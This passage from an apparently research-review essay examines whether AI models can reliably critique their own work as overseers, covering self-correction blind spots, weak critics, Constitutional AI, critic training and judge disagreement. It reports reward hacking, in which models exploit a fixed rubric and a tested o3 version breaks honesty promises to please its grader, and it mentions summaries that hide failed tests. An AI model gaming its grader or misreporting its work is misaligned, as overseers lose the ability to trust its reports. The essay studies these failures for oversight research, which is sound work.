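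The models had the knowledge to correct these errors but didn't use it. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui attributes the problem to training examples, which rarely show anyone making a mistake and correcting it. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of corrections reduced the blind spot by 76.0%. A follow-up, *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), looks for a mathematical reason why writing an error makes a model less able to detect it.

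An overseer could avoid much of this problem by showing the work to the model in a new conversation, as if someone else had written it.

### Does the critic share the author's mistakes?

A new conversation helps much less when the mistakes are the model's own. In Tsui's main experiment, the model hadn't made the errors itself and often had the knowledge to correct them. When Tsui collected errors that models had made in mathematics and factual questions, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8% of them. The sample favored hard cases, because each model had already left the error uncorrected once, but these are also the cases for which an overseer needs a critic.

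Suppose one answer in ten contains such an error, and the critic catches 10.8% of these errors and never raises a false alarm. When the critic flags no error in an answer, the probability that the answer contains one falls only from 10% to 9%. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, about 60% of the older generator's images were faulty, but only 17% of those the critic approved were. That critic was judging another model's work, and the faults were visible in the images.

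A fault reported by an unreliable critic is still useful if the overseer can check it. But when the critic reports no faults, the overseer has to go through the whole work to check that.

Zhao and colleagues tested six models as critics of reasoning that the same six models had written about sound recordings. Four of them, including the two best critics among the open models, Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Step-Audio-R1, were worse at finding errors in their own reasoning than in other models'. The researchers suggest that the same flawed assumption can mislead a model both when it writes its reasoning and when it judges it.

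Another explanation is that good models make subtler errors, which any critic would find harder to catch. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models' summaries were harder to criticize. Suppose a critic scores 60 on its own reasoning and 65 on that of others. If other critics' scores also drop by five points on the same reasoning, the critic isn't especially bad at catching its own errors. The self-critique gap that Zhao and colleagues measured doesn't correct for how hard each model's errors are to catch. Their data could settle the question, since every critic judged reasoning by all six models.

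The result also differs from self-preference, which concerns how highly a judge rates a text. A critic can miss errors in its own reasoning without favoring its own style, and one that does favor it may still find contradictions when asked to look for them.

An obvious remedy is to use a different model as the critic, which doesn't have to be stronger. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, revise its answers using critiques from a model about a quarter of its size. Phi-4's accuracy rose from 61.6% to 72.1% on a test of following explicit instructions, and from 50.5% to 52.0% on graduate-level science questions. A weak critic doesn't need to solve the problem, because pointing out a missing condition may be enough for the stronger model to find its mistake.

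The researchers didn't report how well Phi-4 revised without a critique or with its own, so some of the gain may come from a second try. They also tested Phi-4 with critiques that had turned a correct answer into a wrong one in another attempt, when such critiques existed. The table shows how often at least one of 16 answers was correct.

| | Instructions | Science |
|---|---|---|
| No critique | 77.8% | 83.8% |
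| The weak model's critiques | 90.8% | 90.4% |
| Critiques that had misled Phi-4 elsewhere | 88.0% | 83.3% |

On the science questions, the misleading critiques eliminated the gain, so the quality of the criticism mattered. On the instruction test, they worked almost as well as the ordinary critiques, perhaps because any prompt to reread explicit instructions helps.

A second model is less useful as a check on the first when both have the same weaknesses. The models that played Cards Against Humanity agreed with one another more than with people, and models that share a taste in jokes might share other blind spots.

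### What happens when verdicts become a reward?

Constitutional AI is the best evidence that a model can safely learn from its own judgments, at least for some purposes. Crowd workers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones that Bai and colleagues trained with human labels of harmfulness. Having the model criticize an answer before rewriting it also reduced harmfulness more than having it rewrite the answer directly. The principles dealt mostly with obvious harms, such as hacking into a neighbor's wifi, which a model can recognize far more easily than a subtle error.

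The method doesn't always work as well. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* describes a loss of helpfulness, and an experiment in which the small model Llama 3-8B underwent model collapse, meaning that training on model-written text made it worse.

A judge's verdicts can also go wrong when the judge stays fixed, because the model being trained can learn to exploit its mistakes, as the small Qwen model did with a fixed rubric. Constitutional AI and Rubric Curriculum RL both use fixed judges. In Constitutional AI, the preference model learns from the choices before it supplies the reward, and Rubric Curriculum RL uses a frozen copy of the untrained model. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found that models can learn to please their grader. They tested a late version of OpenAI's o3 from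 a run without safety training. It broke a promise to be honest 87% of the time when trained to believe that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when trained to believe that the grader rewarded honesty.

Training the critic creates another problem. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, first rewarded a critic whenever the author model's revised answer to an arithmetic problem was correct. The critic became too cautious, protecting correct answers but leaving too many wrong ones alone. The researchers then tried a reward of 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one and only 0.2 for keeping a right answer right. That critic became too aggressive and caused the author model to spoil correct answers. Each reward made the critic better at judging one kind of answer, correct or incorrect, and worse at judging the other.

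Their solution has two stages. In the first, the critic earns a reward only for saying correctly whether the answer is right. In the second, the reward is

reward = (1 if the revised answer is correct) + β × (1 if the critic's verdict is correct)

where β is a positive constant, and a penalty keeps the critic close to its state after the first stage. For Qwen2.5-7B, the method improved performance by 9.02% on the kinds of task it trained on and by 5.70% on others.

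The solution requires an answer key, since otherwise nobody could reward a correct verdict. Jin and colleagues also trained their stronger model on weak critiques, keeping only those that led to a correct answer and passed a relevance check. Both studies show that models can learn from criticism without supervision from a stronger model, but they don't show that the criticism stays reliable when nobody knows the right answer, which is the situation scalable oversight is meant for.

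### Do findings about jokes and plots carry over to safety?

Safety-relevant faults include a security hole in a program, a summary that hides a failed test, and advice that could injure someone. One argument for using fiction to learn about such faults is that nobody can look up whether a research plan is wise or a summary fair, just as nobody can look up whether a story is good. Results from arithmetic, where answers can be checked, may overstate how well models criticize their work on such questions.

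Long reports can also contain contradictions that resemble continuity errors in stories. A model may write on page 3 that a test failed, then treat it as passed on page 40. Models of early 2025 did little better than chance at finding continuity errors in stories, and the records of a model's work on a large program can be much longer than those stories, though newer models have become much better at detecting explicit contradictions.

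Stories also test knowledge of rules that nobody wrote down. The lighthouse story never mentions that a deaf man can't be woken by distant cries. Someone who asks a model to free up space on a computer seldom adds that it shouldn't delete the only copy of the family photographs. A critic that checks the work only against the written instructions will miss a violation of either rule.

A model asked to find faults in fiction may also invent them, just as models found puns in sentences that had none. An overseer who receives mostly invented faults will soon stop reading them. In Stav and colleagues' study, Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed its clues in the word game Codenames and changed them in 98.7% of turns, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

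The main argument against applying the findings to oversight is that judging taste differs from finding errors. A model's failure to predict votes for captions is weak evidence about whether it would notice a security hole. Saunders and colleagues made the related point that where people's preferences differ, every answer may be open to criticism from someone, so training a model by rewarding it for avoiding criticism may make no sense.

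*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu et al., 2026) measured how much LLM judges disagree about which qualities an answer has and how much about which qualities matter. The study had 21 judges choose between pairs of answers and compare them on 87 qualities, such as clarity and level of detail, then excluded two judges with a severe position bias. When two of the remaining judges preferred different answers, they still agreed on 85.9% of the comparisons on individual qualities. In one example, nearly all the judges found one workout plan more specific and the other more insightful, but they split 8 to 11 on which was better. Much of the disagreement was therefore about which qualities matter, which developers can adjust for with examples of what a particular audience prefers.

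But the judges also disagreed about errors. When they preferred different answers, they agreed 91.5% of the time on which answer was more harmful, but only 66.0% on which had the more correct final answer and 64.2% on which was more factually accurate. The two lower figures probably exaggerate how often the judges disagree about correctness, because they cover only cases where the judges preferred different answers, and disagreeing about correctness makes that more likely. The high agreement on harmfulness is encouraging, although the judges could agree and still be wrong.

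Another reason to be cautious about the comparison with fiction is that an overseer can check code and proofs without depending on the model's opinion. A programmer can run a program, and a proof checker can verify each step of a proof. Developers can also use these checks to train better critics, as Xi and colleagues did with arithmetic. A model may therefore be a much better critic of its code than of its stories. However, the checks cover only what someone thought to specify. A program can pass every test and still send users' data to the wrong people, and noticing that requires the kind of unwritten knowledge that stories test.

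Results on plots are more relevant to safety than results on ranking jokes, because a plot hole is an error and not a matter of taste. Explanations of jokes fall somewhere in between, because some of their flaws are errors, such as citing a pun the joke doesn't contain, and others, such as dullness, are matters of taste.

Writers usually create plot holes by accident, but some of the faults that worry safety researchers can be deliberate, as when an author makes a misleading report look sound. The misleading summaries in Saunders and colleagues' experiment are closer to these deliberate faults, but people wrote them, so the critic was not looking for flaws it had hidden itself.
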